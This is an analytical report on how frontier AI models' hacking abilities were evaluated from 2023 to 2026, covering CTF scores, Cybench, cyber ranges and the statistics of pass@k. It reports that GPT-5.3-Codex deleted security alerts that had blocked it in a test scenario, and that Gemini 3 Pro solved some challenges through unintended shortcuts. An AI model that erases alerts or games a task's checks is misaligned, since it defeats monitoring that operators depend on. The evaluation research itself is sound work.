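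The design could also have biased the result in either direction. Everybody used the model in the second hour, so some of the novices' improvement may have come from practice. But some sessions ran late, which may have put people under pressure in that hour, and one participant lost time by letting the model finish long answers for the observers' benefit. An hour is also very little time to learn a new tool, and a criminal could take weeks.

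Of the 31 novices, 22 thought the model had helped them learn faster or more efficiently, and 22 found the work less mentally demanding. But participants who felt helped were barely more likely to have sped up (the correlations were all below 0.2). The experts were less impressed, and one wrote that the model "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt".

### From failed tests to little uplift

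Apart from Meta's study, the case for these verdicts has to run from test results to attackers. Put together from the various documents, it goes like this:

1. The model fails at difficult hacking tasks.
2. Attackers can already do what the model does successfully by using other tools.
3. The steps that hold attackers back are not the ones that the model makes easier.
4. The model therefore adds little to what attackers can do.

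OpenAI and Meta asserted the first two premises, OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama. The tests of Claude 3 and GPT-4o are relevant only to the first premise.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise, and some of it is independent. *Cybench* (2024), a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from past competitions, includes a web challenge that the fastest human team solved in six minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved it, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 did not.

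But a model can also fail because of how people test it, and weak elicitation was a serious problem in this period. Meta's previous test set, CyberSecEval 2, showed a model a small program's full source code and asked for an input that would exploit or crash it. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this unrealistically difficult, since human researchers work by trying things and seeing what happens. They let models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and checked each answer automatically.

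GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, rose from 0.05 to 0.71 with a single attempt and to 1.00 with ten. Repeated attempts explain little of this rise, because the model scored only 0.20 with twenty attempts using Meta's original prompt. On more advanced memory errors, its score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with twenty attempts, but some of those problems contained an accidental flaw that made them easy. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, the score was 0.55.

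Meta knew of these results when it tested Llama 3.1, but it still used single prompts for the exploit tests and no advanced prompting for the ransomware attack. It listed both choices as limitations. Anthropic also acknowledged that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of Claude 3's failures. OpenAI did more to elicit GPT-4o's abilities, trying various methods, including custom training where relevant.

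Better elicitation raised the scores but did not change the verdicts. Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. The test problems always contain a flaw, and the model always knows where to send its input, whereas much of the work in real software is finding the right place to look.

An experiment with GPT-4 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign provided evidence against the second premise. Fang and colleagues built an agent, a program that passes the model's commands to ordinary tools and returns the results, and tested it on a set of already disclosed vulnerabilities. According to IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, the agent exploited all but two. GPT-3.5 and the open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. OpenAI had written a year earlier that GPT-4 did not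 improve on existing tools for exploiting vulnerabilities, but by this comparison it did.

But a scanner may be the wrong comparison. Wan and colleagues report that Rohlf, a critic of the experiment, argued that the agent might have applied exploits that others had already published. If so, an attacker could have found the same exploits with a search engine, and the 87% figure would greatly overstate the counterfactual uplift. Outsiders could not easily check this because Fang's team withheld its prompts and test set for ethical reasons.

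Any test that uses old public problems is also open to doubt, because the solutions may be in a model's training data. For this reason, the UK institute AISI wrote ten private CTFs when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AISI, 2024). Memorised solutions would make a model look more capable than it is, so this flaw does not weaken the developers' conclusion that their models were poor hackers.

A model may make an attack cheaper even when the attacker could carry it out without one. The Illinois team estimated that a human expert at $50 an hour would cost 2.8 times as much as its agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities*. If that is right, a group with a fixed budget could attempt nearly three times as many attacks of this kind. The estimate assumes that the expert would have to do the work from scratch, so it overstates the savings wherever a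 published exploit exists.

The third premise has the least evidence behind it, because none of these tests looked at what was holding attackers back. It is plausible for a group that needs a zero-day in a hardened target, since no model of the time could supply one. It is much less plausible for a gang that relies on phishing and writes poor English, because drafting emails may be what limits that gang, and OpenAI's experts found GPT-4 good at drafting them. Microsoft reported in 2024 that attackers might already be using language models for reconnaissance and vulnerability research, so some attackers presumably found them useful.

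The final step also has a gap, because a model that fails alone may still help a person who can supply what it lacks, as Opus's near-working scripts suggest. Meta's experts might have been such people, and they did no better with Llama than without it, but they were working on easy machines, where an expert needs little help.

### How the verdicts held up

Later models solved far harder problems, and by August 2025 OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school CTFs because they were too easy (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). That does not make the earlier verdicts wrong, since they should be judged by what GPT-4, Claude 3 and the other models of that period could do.

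The verdicts hold up well on ability. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes testers who have tracked AI hacking since 2023 and who recalled in 2026 that, two years earlier, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". A later test of GPT-4o fits this description. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025), the model solved 80% of a series of beginners' Linux challenges, mostly by navigating files, decrypting data and running common commands. It did best when a single command was enough, and it struggled with more advanced networking and with keeping track of its working directory. This score is much higher than the 19% OpenAI reported for high-school challenges, but the tasks were easier, and nothing in the results suggests that GPT-4o could have carried out a serious attack.

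OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploitation looks the most doubtful. It was probably fair for the chatbot that the experts tried in 2022 and early 2023, but it was too strong as a claim about the model itself, because a year later an agent built on the same model could exploit flaws that scanners could not. The capability OpenAI was assessing included whatever other people would build on GPT-4, which its experts had not tested.

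The broader claim that these models gave attackers little help has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Large uplift for novices seems unlikely, given how poorly the models did without expert guidance. The models quite possibly saved skilled attackers time and money, but only Meta had measured this, in a small group of experts.

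## Capture-the-flag scores from school level to professional level

In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 1% of OpenAI's professional-level CTFs. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 did so well on them that OpenAI called the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart, and skipped it for GPT-5.5 Pro. The models clearly became much better at these challenges, but the scores do not form one continuous series because OpenAI replaced many of the challenges and changed how its models worked on them.

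### How testers produce a score

OpenAI uses publicly available challenges in five categories: web applications, reverse engineering, attacks on running programs, cryptography and miscellaneous. In a web challenge, for example, the flag is on a machine running flawed software, and the model must attack that software over a network to run its own code on the machine.

An expert at OpenAI assigns each challenge to the high-school, collegiate or professional tier based on the knowledge and skill it requires. Collegiate and professional challenges must involve at least two exploitation steps and require more than copying a textbook example. For example, a player might trick a website into revealing an administrator's login, then use the administrator's upload page to run code that prints the flag.

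Like GPT-4o, the later models worked on a Linux machine with attack tools. OpenAI (2025) reported results for its o3 and o4-mini models only from runs without web browsing, because solutions to public challenges are often online.

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would score about 20% with one attempt per challenge. With twelve attempts, it would score about 93%, because the chance of failing all twelve is 0.8¹², or about 7%.

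Extra attempts raise a model's score less when challenges vary in difficulty. A model that always solves a fifth of the challenges and never solves the rest will score 20% however often it tries. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests on expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five. If the model had had a two-in-three chance of solving every challenge on each attempt, it would have scored about 99.6% with five attempts, so some challenges were probably much harder for it than others.

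OpenAI runs each challenge sixteen times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one complete attempt. It does not explain how it gets from sixteen attempts to twelve. If it averages over all possible sets of twelve, a challenge the model solved once in sixteen attempts counts as 75% solved. If it picks the best twelve, the same challenge counts as fully solved, which makes the score equivalent to pass@16.

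Pass@12 is a reasonable measure of danger if failed attempts do an attacker little harm. Computing time for these challenges is cheap. According to OpenAI, Irregular calculated that GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 per success on challenges about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and $32.80 on simulated network attacks, including the cost of failed attempts. An attacker who studies a copy of a program on their own computer can also fail as often as they like. On a live network, though, any failure might set off an alarm, so the chance of success on the first attempt matters much more.

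### OpenAI's scores from o1 to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The next major models in the series, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. OpenAI found that they did significantly better on capture-the-flag challenges than the earlier ones. With twelve attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level ones.

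Giving GPT-4o ten attempts rather than twelve explains almost none of the difference. If all the professional challenges were equally hard, a model that solved 1% of them in ten attempts would solve about 1.2% in twelve. The set of challenges may also have changed somewhat, since OpenAI counted 172 for GPT-4o and "over 100" for o3.

| Model | Reported | Challenges and attempts | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
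|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 172 challenges, 10 attempts | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Over 100 challenges, 12 attempts | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Over 100 challenges, 12 attempts | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Revised set | – | – | 27% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 2025 | Revised set | – | – | 50% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Revised set, 12 attempts | – | – | 76% |

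The biggest break in the series came in July 2025, when OpenAI revised its set of challenges for the release of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI added more recent challenges, balanced the types across the tiers, and removed challenges that were trivial or tested nothing important. GPT-5's score of 27% a month later is therefore not directly comparable with o3's earlier 59%.

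Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, found that o3 solved 7 of 13 medium challenges and none of 4 hard ones. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 solved 11 of 17 medium challenges and 1 of 6 hard ones on Irregular's tests. GPT-5 was probably slightly better at hacking than o3, and OpenAI's revised capture-the-flag challenges were much harder than its old ones.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports capture-the-flag (CTF) scores of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It does not give the difficulty level, but the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reports results only for professional challenges. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a blog post about that model, gives a score of 50% for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes three jumps in performance on the professional CTFs, one each with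 GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

These models all attempted the revised challenges, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing any of them with o3. But OpenAI also changed how the models handled long tasks, so the scores reflect both the model and its working method. The scores are also a poor measure of reliability. If 76% is a pass@12 score and all the challenges were equally hard, the model succeeded in only about 11% of its attempts.

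OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-5.3-Codex seem to conflict. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional CTFs, with "no material change in peak CTF performance". But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published the same day, reports CTF scores of 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for the older one. The 67.4% is also lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76%, even though GPT-5.2-Codex was supposed to have beaten that model.

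The announcement's 77.6% almost certainly came from different challenges or a different number of attempts. Fewer attempts would explain both results, because if GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same challenges as its predecessor but more reliably, its pass@1 would rise while its pass@12 stayed the same. The announcement does not give the number of attempts, so the score does not belong in the table's series. In March 2026, OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, closely matched GPT-5.3-Codex across the company's cyber tests.

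### Claude's scores on Cybench

Anthropic used Cybench to test a broad range of hacking skills. The benchmark has 40 tasks from four competitions, but Anthropic ran only 35 of the tasks because of limits in its infrastructure. By April 2026, Opus 4.5 had scored 0.89, Sonnet 4.6 had scored 0.96, and Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had both scored 1.00, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

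Anthropic reports pass@1 here, which is the average success rate of a single attempt. It ran each task ten times with Mythos Preview and thirty times with the other models. These repetitions make the estimate more precise without raising it, unlike the extra attempts in pass@12. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts. The score for Opus 4.6 may be rounded, in which case the model could have failed up to five of its 1,050 attempts.

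Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some correct answers wrong, and warned that the corrected scores might differ from those it had published earlier. The four scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not safely with those in older system cards. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale. If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, a model that solves half the tasks loses 1.5 percentage points, while a model that solves them all loses 3 and appears to have failed some.

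Opus 4.5 scored 0.89 on Cybench, counting single attempts, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released at about the same time, scored 76% on OpenAI's revised tasks with twelve attempts allowed. Opus 4.5 probably scored higher because Cybench's tasks are easier. They may also be more familiar to the models, since they come from old competitions. Memorised solutions would raise scores, so they don't weaken the earlier conclusions that models were poor hackers, but they make a perfect score less impressive.

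### Google's hard challenges

Google had less reason to worry about memorised solutions because it developed its fifty challenges with an outside company. They cover reconnaissance, building and using attack tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack. Google concentrated on the twelve hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which was enough to pass Google's alert threshold.

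Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the eleven through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly. Without those two, the score would be 9 out of 12, still a clear improvement.

The varying number of attempts is a more serious problem for the comparison. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved after one success. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would have an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. The rise from 6 to 11 is good evidence of greater skill only if the two generations had similar numbers of attempts.

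### What drove the rise

Reasoning training probably explains much of the improvement between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and says that they learn to recognise their mistakes and try different strategies. GPT-4o had often stuck with a failing strategy. OpenAI attributed o3's CTF scores specifically to better use of tools and the ability to benefit from long attempts, but these may also result from the training, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Pattern Labs noticed that o3 still planned poorly at times, mistaking a small setback for a serious failure and changing its whole strategy.

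Scores rose in late 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI named the model's improved handling of long tasks as one of the primary causes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking commands often print long logs that fill it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a feature called compaction, which let it carry on coherently from one context window into the next, and OpenAI allowed it up to ten windows.

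Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction, and found it no better than GPT-5. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. On OpenAI's challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5. This suggests that much of that gain came from being able to work longer, and that the model's hacking knowledge improved little. The evidence is indirect, because Irregular and OpenAI used different challenges. A proper test would run one model on the same challenges with and without compaction, but OpenAI's card does not report one.

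Specialised training seems to have mattered less. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI trained directly to find software vulnerabilities, yet its pass@12 on professional CTFs did not improve. The model's announcement gives CTF scores of 67.7% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2 and 67.4% for its coding version, so extra training in programming made no visible difference either. GPT-5.3-Codex did score higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, by 13 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests general command-line work, and by 10 points on the announcement's CTFs. This fits AISI's view, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking ability is a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

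Models also score higher when they are allowed more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a challenge, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. A developer that sets a lower limit will report a lower score for the same model.

### What a solved challenge does not show

All three developers warn against treating CTFs as small versions of real attacks. OpenAI points out that CTFs do not test whether a model can coordinate a long campaign, invent false identities for phishing, disguise its activity as normal behaviour, or adapt when defenders respond. They also lack the messy data and the financial and technical systems an attacker would find in a real organisation. Anthropic calls such tests "gamified" and thinks a model's work on real code is a better guide to its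 ability.

Two results support these warnings. Google's original challenges test single tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in that set, but none of the 13 new challenges in which Google combined several stages of an attack. Claude Mythos Preview had a perfect score on Cybench, but found no new exploits when outside testers placed it in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

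Irregular's results also show that the models' skills improved unevenly. The table gives the average success rate in each of Irregular's three categories.

| Model | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evading detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
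| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because Irregular changed its selection of challenges over time. When it reran GPT-5.2-Codex for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex, the older model's success rate on network attacks was 68%, down from 79%. But scores in the first two columns rose by more than sixty points, far more than such variation could explain, while those in the third hardly changed. Irregular left out the easy challenges for at least one of the later models, so evasion may have improved somewhat even though the average stayed flat.

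GPT-5.5 solved all of these challenges at least once, so a pass@k score with enough attempts would have been 100% in all three categories. But an intruder who evades detection in only about half of their attempts would still have a serious problem. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw weak operational security as one of the limits on using the model in real attacks.

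## Multi-stage network intrusion tests

A CTF gives a model a target that has a flaw and indicates roughly where to look. A cyber range gives it only a goal, such as copying a file from a company's cloud storage, and the model must work out which machines to attack and in what order. If it overlooks a password on the first machine, it may have no way into the third.

Completing a chain of steps is much harder than completing each step separately. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and only one try at each, it would finish the attack about 3% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would need about a 98.4% chance at each step. Models can do better than this by noticing that a step has failed and trying something else, so a range tests error recovery as well as hacking skill.

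A range can also test whether a model recognizes what it needs to do without being told. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model has to notice that an internal server is running a modified program, find a copy elsewhere on the network, work out how it functions, and then attack the server. In a reverse engineering CTF, the model is told to take a program apart. OpenAI found that earlier models succeeded in the range scenario only when testers supplied memory addresses that the exploit needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them.

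### OpenAI's Cyber Range in 2025

OpenAI introduced its Cyber Range with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The harder of its two scenarios imitated a small online shop, with two ordinary computers, a server for building software, a web server and a cloud storage container. The model started with access to one computer. It had to find an administrator's password, use it to take over the web server, and use that server's credentials to reach sensitive files in the cloud. The easier scenario had only two machines, and OpenAI thought it resembled a CTF more than a real network.

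OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help. The model received only the goal and a login, those plus a rough plan, or part of the code for the attack. None of the five models OpenAI tested, from GPT-4o to o3, solved either scenario with the goal alone or with the plan, even in twelve attempts. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably.

OpenAI also recorded that the models made little progress in the shop scenario without help. With the plan, which identified the parts of the network that mattered, o3 and o4-mini got much further but could not get their own code running on the web server. They got past that point when OpenAI supplied code for the attack. The models therefore needed help both to find the route and to carry out its hardest step. In the easier scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone unaided and failed only at the final exploit.

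GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released seven months later, could solve both scenarios. This is probably the clearest sign of progress in the series, because OpenAI kept changing the rest of the range. It added scenarios when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so pass rates from different system cards are not comparable.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessors

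The February 2026 card compares four models on eleven older scenarios and four new ones. The results are easier to interpret when the two groups are separated.

| Model | All 15 scenarios | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (60%) | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 (47%) | 7 | No result |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (53%) | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 (80%) | 10 | 2 |

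OpenAI's 47% score for GPT-5.2 Thinking counts the four scenarios without a recorded result as failures. The model solved 64% of the eleven scenarios with results, still the lowest score of the four models. On the same eleven, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 73%, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 82% and GPT-5.3-Codex 91%.

GPT-5.3-Codex solved four more scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex but only three more than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and two of those three were new scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already solved nine of the eleven older scenarios, which left little room for improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten.

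Because a single success in sixteen trials counts as a pass, some results partly depend on luck. A model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time, so two equally able models could easily get different results. Luck may be why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved two scenarios that both GPT-5.2 models failed.

Allowing sixteen trials may be reasonable when the attacker is a criminal willing to attack any shop, who can try sixteen similar ones and needs only one success. It may be too generous when the attacker is a spy who wants one ministry's files, because the spy can't reset the ministry's network after each failed attempt.

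OpenAI contradicts itself about a scenario in which the model must use an internal messaging service to gain wider access. In its table, GPT-5.2-Codex solved the scenario and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed, but in its commentary, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the only earlier model to have succeeded. The table is probably right, since it matches the published pass rates. GPT-5.3-Codex failed this scenario but solved the other ten older ones. The failure does not necessarily mean that it was worse than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI discovered an unintended weakness in the scenario during GPT-5.2-Codex's release and later fixed it, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have used a shortcut that was unavailable to GPT-5.3-Codex.

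OpenAI's descriptions of individual attempts are more informative than the pass marks. One scenario gives the model an unreliable connection to the machines it controls, so it has to keep testing which channels work and wait for replies. The attack is simple, and OpenAI thought the hard part was sustaining it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI saw sustain it reliably. In another scenario, OpenAI expected the model to look up a recently disclosed flaw on the web, but the model had no web access and found the flaw by probing the service directly.

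GPT-5.3-Codex also found two routes that OpenAI had not intended, both through logging systems that exposed secrets. In one case, the model had set off so many alerts that the scenario blocked it from finishing. It found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this route, the model tried similar things and failed. In the other case, the model solved the scenario in the intended way after OpenAI closed the unintended route.

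### Mythos Preview and the British ranges

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of an outside tester's private cyber ranges. The range simulated a corporate network with ordinary weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The tester estimated that an expert would need more than ten hours to complete it. The model failed to complete a second range, which simulated the computers that control industrial equipment (operational technology).

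Anthropic does not name the tester, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published very similar findings. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

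AISI said Mythos Preview failed its industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the result showed little about whether the model could attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, within weeks, a newer version of the same model finished the industrial range in three of ten attempts and the corporate range in six. A conclusion in April that AI could not get through such a network would have been out of date by May, even though no new model had been released.

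OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI first found GPT-5.5 completed the test in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three of ten. The table shows AISI's results on the corporate range.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average progress, of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
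| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial range is better evidence that it had improved. Average progress is also more informative than a count of complete attacks because it uses every attempt.

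AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that finished three attempts in ten would cost under $300 per completed attack. By comparison, twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $1,000 at the $50 an hour that the Illinois researchers assumed in 2024.

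Models with downloadable weights are months behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far on the corporate range as Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 per attempt. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan. In July, another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to a joint British and American assessment cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, with their safeguards switched off for the test. Developers of closed models can restore those safeguards before release, but nobody can impose them on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

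### CyScenarioBench

GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's own scenarios but none in CyScenarioBench, a multi-stage test that Irregular ran on it at the same time. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can coordinate an operation, choose correctly between branches, obey constraints, and recover when the network is in an unexpected state. The model's high score on OpenAI's scenarios was therefore weak evidence that it could solve a different set.

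OpenAI's models improved quickly on this test. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the ten scenarios. Within seven months, Astra had solved nine of them at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier OpenAI models had between them already solved eight of those nine.

The average success rate, a better measure of reliability, was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, and 59% for Astra. Astra failed every attempt at one scenario, so if each scenario counts equally, it must have succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at the others. That is far more than the one success in sixteen attempts needed for a pass on OpenAI's Cyber Range.

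CyScenarioBench also became more important to OpenAI's evidence. The tests OpenAI lists for Astra's cyber assessment do not include Cyber Range and concentrate on finding and exploiting software flaws. Irregular's CyScenarioBench supplied the test of whole operations.

### Networks without defenders

Almost all of these results come from networks that nobody was defending. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Anthropic also says that the ranges Mythos Preview attacked had no active defences. OpenAI's Cyber Range included a scenario with detection rules and a temporary lockout. Among models with recorded results, only GPT-5.3-Codex solved it, in the attempt where it deleted the alerts.

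The lack of defenders matters most for long attacks. Models get through a long chain by retrying failed steps, and on an undefended range they can do this as often as their budget allows. On a monitored network, every failed login or noisy scan is another chance for someone to notice. Modest differences in detection make a large difference to the result. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts at a 32-step attack on an undefended network. If each step had a 5% chance of provoking a response that ended the attack, the model would finish about 12%. At 2% per step, it would finish about 31%. These probabilities are hypothetical, and real ones would depend on the company and on whether anybody reads its alerts.

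There is fairly good evidence that models are noisy attackers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Undefended ranges don't penalize noise, so some of it may disappear when stealth is part of the task. But Irregular's evasion challenges require stealth, and OpenAI's models have barely improved on them since o3. Astra's average success rate on them was 52%, while it succeeded every time on Irregular's simulated network attacks and on its challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

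*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent range from Fudan University that includes some of the missing defences. Its eight simulated company networks contain 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services meant to expose intruders. In some, an AI model defends the network by reacting to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Some machines restart during the test, so an attacker who has not secured a way back in loses access.

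Liu and colleagues tested six models, each with a program that let it run commands. The best combination, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks on these networks across three runs, and completed 43.9% in at least one of them. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, excluding twelve runs that ended when the model refused to attack.

AISI counted only complete takeovers of its corporate range, which GPT-5.5 achieved in three of ten attempts. The model's 31.7% on Liu and colleagues' eight networks includes credit for individual machines it took over along the way, so it probably did much worse on those networks than on AISI's. The best models took over nearly everything in some of the eight networks and never got beyond the entry point in others.

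The two tests differed in more than their defences. Liu and colleagues' networks had many more decoys, and the model had to break into the first machine itself, whereas AISI's attacks start after the attacker has gained access. Liu and colleagues also stopped each run after 500 steps or two hours. They did not run the same network with and without defenders, which would have shown how much the defences mattered.

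Liu and colleagues provide some evidence about clutter. GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3% when they told it the network's layout and specific weaknesses. Finding the right targets was evidently part of the difficulty, but the model still failed most tasks with this information. Several models improved very little when given only the layout, because they still had to connect the steps.

In failed runs, models spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable flaw, where an experienced tester would have moved on. On one network, they broke into an internal wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that would have opened the next system. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built specially for security testing, failed on the same network. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 failed in one run when it attacked a service with a standard tool, but succeeded in another by writing its own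 exploit.

When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the models could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly touched the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Antivirus software alone might not stop such an attacker, but a company that also watches its honeypots would have a good chance of catching it.

Weak configurations are another reason for caution about results from ranges. Designers always build at least one route to the goal into a range, and a real network may not have one. But outdated software and reused passwords are common in real networks, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses of this kind. A poorly secured range is therefore a fair model of a poorly secured company, though it provides little evidence about a careful one.

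These tests usually begin with the attacker already inside the network, as in OpenAI's two original scenarios and AISI's ranges. This is reasonable if attackers can buy stolen passwords, but it means an "end-to-end" success on these ranges omits the entry stage. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had just the addresses of fifteen web applications, and it found and exploited only 16.1% of their 110 vulnerabilities. An attacker may need only one, however, and over three runs the model found at least one vulnerability in twelve of the fifteen applications.

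Tidy test networks can also make an attack harder by leaving out the accidental weaknesses that real networks contain. GPT-5.3-Codex used two such weaknesses in OpenAI's own range. Testers can make tests somewhat more realistic by giving a model more freedom. According to OpenAI, AISI switched on internet access in some range tests so that models could find their own tools as a real attacker would, but this led to incidents outside the test network.

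The developers and AISI mostly kept their conclusions within these limits. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" without human help. AISI concluded nearly the same, provided the attacker already had access to the network, and wrote that it could not be sure about well-defended systems. The results support both conclusions. They give less support for concluding that a model meets OpenAI's High threshold, because the threshold's condition on whole attacks requires "reasonably hardened" targets, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test range did not yet represent a hardened target.

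AISI expected undefended ranges to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models, and in May 2026 it was developing ranges with active defences. In July, it reported that its ranges still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts.

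## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

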